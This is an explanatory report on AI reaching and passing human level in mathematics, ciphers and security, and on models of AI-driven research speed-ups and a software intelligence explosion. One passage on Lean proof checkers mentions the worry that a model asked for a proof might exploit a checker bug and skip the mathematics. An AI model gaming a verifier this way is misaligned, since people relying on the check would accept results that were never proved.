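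### Mathematics since September 2026

Much bigger results followed within four months. Computers checked most of them using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough for software to verify every step.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Part played by people | Computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, with an external force | Organised the agents; earlier mathematicians devised the strategy | Yes |
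| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Mostly one prompt per problem | About 45% of papers |
| 26 October | Existence half of Yang–Mills | Earlier human work underlies the proof | Yes |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes, without a force | Two mathematicians worked with AI | Yes |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | One expert guided the AI for months | Yes |
| 2 December | One case of Cohen–Lenstra | A mathematician guided a team of agents | Main theorems |

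The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed somewhere becoming infinite within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution, as one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. Proving any one of four official statements settles the problem. Statements A and B are that flows stay smooth, and C and D are that they can break down. OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved both C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and a shrinking, stretching vortex speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

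The system answered the question as the institute wrote it, but most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without any external force, which is a harder question. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre: "The most important problem is unsolved." Later in September, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case, because the blow-up disappears without the specially designed force.

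Only two months later, on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the unforced case that they had produced with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) outlines the strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao lists a Lean version of the proof, but a day later Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that a key numerical calculation was still unpublished.

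OpenAI's September proof needed little mathematical guidance from its staff but much organisation. They gave the four statements to separate groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and message each other. After a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the project started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

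The AI built on a basic strategy developed by humans, which Quanta Magazine traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had spent several years building flows out of an infinite series of layers, each of which behaves well, but which together blow up. Their construction needed a rough force, which the prize rules don't allow. The remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force, which was hard and which people had failed to do.

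Writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to do the same for the 166-page paper, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The estimate is rough, and it compares hours of human labour with a computer system's elapsed time. Even if it is ten times too high, the work would have taken one person more than six years. AI has sped up both the search for proofs and the checking of them, which used to be a slow step in mathematics.

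### The 722 manuscripts

The October release shows that a model can produce mathematical results with hardly any help. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 groups. Almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. The Navier–Stokes proof may have taken several hundred thousand agent-hours.

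If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. A mathematician could not attempt 4,000 open problems in a lifetime, so this success rate would be extraordinary for a person, though it is low for a machine. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the three withdrawn preprints contained a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, found in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them, which takes far longer than three hours per paper.

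Later that month OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the existence proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on.

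### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he found with Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a family of similar functions. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them.

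People had to be sure that such a long piece of code proved what it was supposed to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they settled that question within a day. Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained the formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined it there. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

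A year earlier, fewer people would have thought those two checkers necessary. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote one of them because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean itself. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen a model do so without being told to.

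Alpöge supplied the starting idea, which combined two techniques from a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right version of the problem. Claude did most of the later work, using areas of number theory in which Alpöge has little expertise. In a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of the October results. The year's most famous result is therefore among those with the most human input, and it isn't clear how far Claude would have got without Alpöge.

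The most recent result, Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, also had a human guide. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents running on an internal version of the company's Gemini 4 model. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which measure how far factorisation into primes fails to be unique in certain number systems.

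### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after the first Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. In the past, solving a deep problem usually brought understanding too, because it required new ideas that others could learn and use elsewhere.

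The proofs of 20 November illustrate the objection. Tao ranks three of them by how well people have digested them. The proof about frictionless fluids is readable, the one for Navier–Stokes is technically readable but still needs to be written up properly, and the one for Riemann exists only as code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary mathematical language runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the figure as more than 250,000, which he later said was a joke. He thinks most of the proof will turn out to be unnecessary.

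Explanation, like choosing what to prove, is therefore a part of mathematics in which AI has not yet surpassed people. The proofs are still useful. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and mathematicians can now rely on those conclusions. Engineers and AI developers can often use a fact without knowing why it is true.

Even for proving theorems alone, it is hard to say when AI reached professional level. July 2025 is probably too early, since an Olympiad medallist is still a school pupil. May 2026 is, if anything, too late, because by then a model had answered a question that professionals had failed to answer for 80 years. If the interval ended with the Riemann proof, AI took between six and sixteen months to go from the level of an ordinary professional to beyond the best unaided people. A stricter standard might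 require a model to prove something comparable without an expert's help.

### Ciphers and software flaws

At about the same time, in the autumn, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). An engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

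The models seem to have passed human level in about a month, but the human standard is uncertain. Few people work on old ciphers, many of them in their spare time, so a letter might have stayed unread for two centuries because nobody had spent enough hours on it. The models may have done better than past attempts without doing better than a good codebreaker could with a year to spare.

Computer security is a better comparison because it has professionals with strong incentives. Their work involves at least two skills, finding a flaw in a program and turning it into a working attack (exploiting it). In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found that the model exploited flaws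 at a level the previous trend would have reached about seven months later, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Evidence about finding flaws has since become stronger. According to Genewein and colleagues, the system that discovered nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux also confirmed them and drafted repairs. Breitner describes a short burst of flaw discoveries in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. Experts had relied on the kernel for years and found very few serious errors. Security has no agreed rating like Elo that covers both people and AI, so we can't date when AI went from competent to superhuman. But the Mythos case shows that a field can move more than half a year ahead of its trend in one step.

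### Using these intervals to predict a take-off

Measured from professional level, the interval was roughly nine years for chess, less than two for Go and about one for mathematics. This is a decline, but three fields are too few to establish a trend. The decline seems much steeper, from decades in chess to about a year in mathematics, when the longest figures start with a beginner and the mathematics figure starts near professional level.

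Developers have also been increasing computing power and improving algorithms faster than they used to. If the computing power available for chess grew by the long-run factor of 1.5 a year, it increased about 400-million-fold over 49 years. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which would produce the same increase in less than nine years. The chess figure leaves out better algorithms, and including them would make the total increase larger. On this view, the human range is not particularly short, and AI now crosses it quickly because developers are spending so much. If growth in effective compute slowed after AI reached human level, later crossings could take longer, unless AI's own research made up the difference.

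Selection is another concern, since people seldom hear about the problems AI doesn't solve. A company could try a thousand famous problems and announce only the three that happened to suit its model. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that the Riemann hypothesis answers this objection, because for decades people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. This is a good reply to the charge that companies pick their targets afterwards, but it doesn't show that success is typical. The October figures are more useful for judging how typical it is, because they include the roughly 90% of problems on which the model published no progress. The September project also began with every open Millennium problem and solved one, although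 OpenAI moved its agents off the others before they had made a full attempt.

All of these fields are formal or easy to score, which made it easier to train AI for them. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is no recorded example of AI going from competent to superhuman in a field where experts disagree about what counts as good work, or where it takes years to tell whether work is good. The persuasion experiments come closest, but even there researchers could score the result after each conversation.

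People had to improve the chess and Go programs themselves, but in a take-off, a human-level AI could help with its own improvement. That is a reason to expect the next crossings to be faster. However, AI will reach human level across most cognitive tasks only once it has caught up in the fields where it is now weak. Progress may be slowest in those fields, and we can't tell from the record in chess or mathematics how long AI would take to go from average to outstanding in them.

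The record counts against the idea that AI naturally slows down or stops at human level. Programs went straight past the best people in chess and Go, and language models did much the same in proving theorems. Anyone who expects a long pause at human level in another field needs a specific reason, such as little room to improve on human performance or a need for slow experiments. The record also makes it reasonable to expect that AI could go from professional to superhuman within a year or two in a single field where results can be checked.

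This history gives less support to the idea that AI will surpass humans in many fields at about the same time. Chess programs surpassed everyone about 20 years before AI did so at proving theorems, a gap much longer than the final stretch to superhuman performance took in either field. But engineers built chess programs for chess alone, and their success was of little use in other fields. The models of 2026 are general-purpose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, both decoded the letter to Napoleon's general and translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean.

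## Speed, copying and shared learning as a head start

Chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players by playing better moves. Under Premise 2, a system that thinks no better than one expert would still get far ahead of people, because it works faster, never rests, and runs in many copies that share what they learn. If the premise is right, AI will already be partway to superintelligence when it reaches human level.

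### Speed, number and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better, as people think better than chimpanzees, which wouldn't discover calculus even if one had a thousand years or a thousand worked together.

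Premise 2 is only about speed and number. Bostrom added that a system with any one of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to build the other two, so the distinction matters mostly for what a system can do at first.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. An AI can read several books within seconds, and it thinks faster with more computing power. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running. Its operators can copy it exactly, including its memories, and pause or restart the copies as demand changes. The copies can also share their experience.

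Copies can share what they learn by reading each other's records. If they are identical, developers can also average the adjustments that training makes to each copy's internal numbers and apply the result to all of them. A million copies that each worked for a week would have about 19,000 years of experience between them. Genewein and colleagues warn that learning from records of others' actions can be a poor substitute for acting directly. A record of a doctor's decisions might omit what the doctor noticed about the patient, and a system that learned from it could misunderstand why a treatment worked.

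### What one fast copy can do

Suppose that a copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and works all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40. In one week it does

10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42

person-weeks of work, which is nearly a working year. Ten times human speed is the low end of what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects. *Counting AGIs* quotes his forecast of millions of instances that take in information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

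Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence involves 200,000 years of expert work. If each copy of an AI did 42 person-years of work a year, about 4,800 copies would put in the same number of hours within a year. The main question about premise 2 is whether those hours would produce the same results.

Speed alone has already made AI superhuman in one respect, by giving it a lead over champion debaters in the persuasion experiments. But speed only shortens the time spent thinking, so a copy that has to wait six months for trial results gains little from it.

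### How many copies a company could run

In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson estimated that the computers that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second. He started from an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over about four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token takes GPT-4 about 10¹² calculations, so the same computers could produce three million tokens a second.

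Davidson then assumed that each new generation would be ten times as large and would train on ten times as much data. Training would need 100 times as much computing power, but running a copy would need only ten times as much, so each generation's training computers could run ten times as many copies as the previous generation's. Two generations after GPT-4, they could run 30 million copies. If each copy were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, a company with 300 such researchers would increase its research staff 100,000-fold. It could also choose to run a million copies that think ten times as fast as people instead of ten million at human speed.

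Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens of text that OpenAI's models produce each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate counts only work on tasks that AI can already do.

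Measurements on real machines give a rough check. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) reports that eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could serve 16 simultaneous sessions of Kimi K3, a large model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data centres had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. If one B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, OpenAI could have run 1.4 million sessions at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as nearly 6 million full-time workers. The figure is probably low, because large companies serve models more efficiently than a small set-up like imec's.

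The industry's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that it grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the chips manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of memory, could run 33 to 171 million agents at once worldwide using the best models, according to Epoch AI's list of its reports, *Economic impact of AI*. According to the same list, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company with a tenth of the new chips could therefore run 3 to 17 million agents, if it used the chips for nothing else.

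AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts higher speeds, with a leading company running a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. This would take only 6% of the company's computing power, after large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

Davidson's 100,000-fold increase looks somewhat high for now. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would be about 23,000 times his 300 researchers, and about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at all the frontier companies combined. To use that many copies for its own research, a company would also have to take most of them away from paying customers.

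### The falling price of AI work

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's debugging would cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, in early 2025 one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

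If costs fall as fast as these prices, a fixed budget that runs a million copies could run 25 million after two years at the fivefold-a-year rate and 169 million at the thirteenfold rate. But prices also fall because companies compete, and Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. Price cuts from these causes don't help a company run more copies of its own models on its own chips.

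Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models, adjusted them for quality, and found a much slower decline. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens.

| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Fixed test score, when AI first reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold |
| Fixed test score, two years later (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold |
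| Fixed score in mathematics (Roodman and Bye) | 16- to 19-fold |
| Fixed score in game-based puzzles (Roodman and Bye) | 7- to 10-fold |
| Fixed test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | About 2-fold |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None |

These estimates are compatible if buyers spend the savings on newer models that think for longer. Last year's AI then becomes abundant while the newest stays expensive. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with costlier models. imec's comparison of two open models shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 62.5% for GLM-5.2. But K3 took about 50% longer per task and needed a more expensive machine, which served 16 sessions while GLM's served 24. Some of the tasks may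 have been in K3's training data, so its real lead could be smaller.

The first system to match an expert may therefore be too expensive to copy by the million. Suppose that an hour of expert-level work costs $10,000 when AI can first do it. After two years, the price would be about $59 at Roodman and Bye's average rate of decline, $400 if it fell fivefold each year, and $2,300 at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. The advantage of running many copies would then arrive a year or several years after human-level AI, although a company might pay the early price for its most valuable research.

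### Many copies on one problem

Ten copies of a researcher make less progress than one researcher who works ten times as fast, because copies may duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists often model the rate of progress as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, an illustrative value, ten times as many researchers make progress 3.2 times as fast, and Davidson's workforce, which is 100,000 times as large, makes progress about 316 times as fast. Making every researcher ten times as fast cuts the time for each step of thinking to a tenth, including steps that must be done in order.

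Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even this formula is too optimistic, because it implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. For more engineers to work at once, they need better ways to divide up the work, such as an accurate simulator for running tests in parallel, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology". If this technology improves more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, many of the additional researchers will contribute little.

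Trammell also gives reasons to expect that more AIs than people could usefully work together on research. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can exchange code and experimental logs without years of education. He expects a large one-off increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but thinks there will still be a limit. He thinks hardly anyone has studied how large that limit is, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping.

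The Navier–Stokes project is the largest recent case, though it was not an experiment of this kind. If all 10,000 agents in the successful group had worked from start to finish, they would have done about 420 person-years of work in less than four days. OpenAI's method of passing ideas between groups of agents is what Trammell calls parallelization technology. The result shows that a very large team can solve a very hard problem, but nobody has reported whether 1,000 agents would have solved it almost as soon.

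The losses mostly disappear when copies work on different things. OpenAI's October results came almost entirely from single agents working on separate problems, so the agents had little to coordinate. Large projects can also be divided among copies. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-run conversion of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such work can be split by file, and the old program shows what the new one should do. A field with thousands of separate problems can therefore use far more copies than a field in which everything depends on one problem.

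### Shared blind spots and missing ideas

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. Now suppose that the average is still 1%, but only because the system has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others. Five hundred attempts will solve almost all of the first half and none of the rest. If copies share a blind spot, running more of them makes little difference.

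Trammell considers it a severe limitation of present systems that copies of an AI think alike. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since they can train copies to think differently.

Forecasting gives a partial test, because averaging many forecasts removes errors only if the forecasters err in different directions. In Metaculus' spring season, a team of all the bots did much worse than a team of the ten best, so having more forecasters did not make up for being less selective. Shared errors may partly explain the gap, but so may the number of weak bots in the larger team, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

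The year's mathematical results are mixed evidence on whether many attempts can make up for a missing idea. People supplied the basic strategy for the first Navier–Stokes proof and the starting idea for the Riemann proof, but OpenAI's model settled the unit distance conjecture with a solution that people had missed. A much better test would be to count how many of the problems left over from the October release could be solved with a thousand prompts each, but nobody has reported this.

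Genewein and colleagues also discuss why machines might be worse at forming new concepts. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people can only take in and pass on information slowly, which forces them to compress what they know into abstractions. AI can exchange far more information, so it may never need to compress what it knows in the same way. Genewein and colleagues reply that models already learn many human abstractions from human text, but they aren't sure this is enough.

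Even when one copy has the right idea, someone or something has to pick it out from the others. Lean checks proofs, and running a program confirms many software flaws. If no quick test exists, a million copies produce a million proposals that are still difficult to judge.

Speed and a large number of copies are therefore enough for work that divides well and has a reliable test, such as converting software, searching code for flaws or translating proofs into Lean. A system no better than one good professional could outdo large organisations at this work once its copies were affordable. Speed is more useful than extra copies for a long argument that one mind has to carry from start to finish. Choosing a research direction or inventing a concept needs higher-quality thinking, unless a person of the same ability would get there with more time. AI research includes both sorts of work. A company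 can easily give a thousand agents a thousand experiments to run, but it still needs good judgement about which ones are worth running.

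## Whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding itself up

AI research matters more to take-off speed than any other field, because progress there speeds up progress in the rest. A system that surpasses AI researchers produces better AI, which can then work on theorems, drugs and contracts, and on improving AI again. If AI mastered AI research last, this feedback would come too late to make much difference to the other fields.

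Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI to take over AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work best, and whoever automates it first gains a large commercial advantage. Feedback can also be quick, because a company can use better software in its own research almost at once, whereas it usually has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

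Milder loops of this kind are common, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think this loop differs in how much of the work AI would do, since each improvement would speed up a growing share of the research. They argue that the size of the workforce matters because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. That makes an initial speed-up plausible, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

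### The feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, with no need for more hardware. In its simplest form, their model has two quantities. A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of computers. C is cumulative research effort, which is all the work that people or AI have ever put into improving the software. The model relates them by

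A = Cʳ

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (C). Doubling C makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

The second step is that more efficient software increases research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. Research effort per month is therefore proportional to software efficiency, A.

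To double A, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce has meanwhile doubled, which halves the time that any given amount of effort takes. Each doubling therefore lasts

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the previous one. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at the same pace. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

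Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and how long they take depends heavily on r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 100% | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 3.6 years | 160 months |

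A small error in r matters because the same factor applies to every doubling, so the error compounds. If r is 1.1, the first ten doublings take 23 months, and if it is 0.9, they take 43. The first twenty take 35 months in one case and 137 in the other. After that, in the model, all later doublings take only another 14 months in total if r is 1.1, however many there are, while if r is 0.9 each doubling takes longer than the last. Telling which case to expect requires measuring r to within about 0.1, and no existing estimate is nearly that precise.

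### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort over the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a simple example. The efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07.

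In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier used the record of computer chess. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started from data on computer vision and adjusted the result for scarce computing power and for AI getting smarter as well as cheaper.

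| Estimate | Field or basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Several measures of efficiency, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
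| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates are also not fully independent, because several rely on the same kind of data and sometimes on the same field.

One problem is that nobody agrees on how fast software has improved. Tadepalli combines four measures. If each is divided by the same growth in staff, the results are very different:

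| Measure of software efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science exam, excluding better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training efficiency that don't depend on the size of the model | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

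The last row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without later inventions. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from inventions whose benefit grows with the amount of computing power. This is a serious problem for the feedback model, which assumes that computing power stays fixed. Many past software gains may have been available only because companies kept buying more chips, in which case r without new chips would be lower than the record suggests. An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, though, since a company that already has enormous data centres could still find improvements that work at that scale.

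Research effort is just as hard to measure. Tadepalli counts the staff of leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Including the computing power used for experiments in research effort would lower r to 0.8. Ho and Whitfill count people who have published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields and includes people who contributed very little.

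Chan and colleagues point out that some errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for it to use, which account for a large part of recent progress. The formula is also untested at the speeds in question, because economists have mostly checked it against technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, with a slowly growing research workforce. On this evidence, an r slightly above 1 is a reasonable guess, but a value of 0.7 would surprise few people who know the data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would settle more than further analysis of the historical record.

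### How fast and how far an explosion would go

Chan and colleagues work through an example using Ho and Whitfill's average figures, which imply an r of about 1.4. They assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

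The averages in this calculation imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because duplicated work should make the gain less than a doubling. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the speed and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. More duplication would delay it further but wouldn't prevent the explosion as long as r stayed above 1.

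Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model begins when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This immediately speeds up software progress by a factor somewhere between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. From then on, r determines whether progress accelerates or slows. Software can't become more efficient for ever, so the model includes a ceiling, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times the starting efficiency.

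They ran the model many times with different values and measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting progress from all sources. About 60% of the runs produced at least three years of progress within one year, and about 40% did so within four months. About 20% produced at least ten years of progress within one year. They think thirty years of progress in one year would need a fundamentally new approach to AI.

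Three years of progress at the recent rate corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or the ten doublings in the earlier example. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what twice that much progress could mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, might end with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people. These would be better than top experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. That would make them far superhuman at AI research, but they might not be as good at medicine or law.

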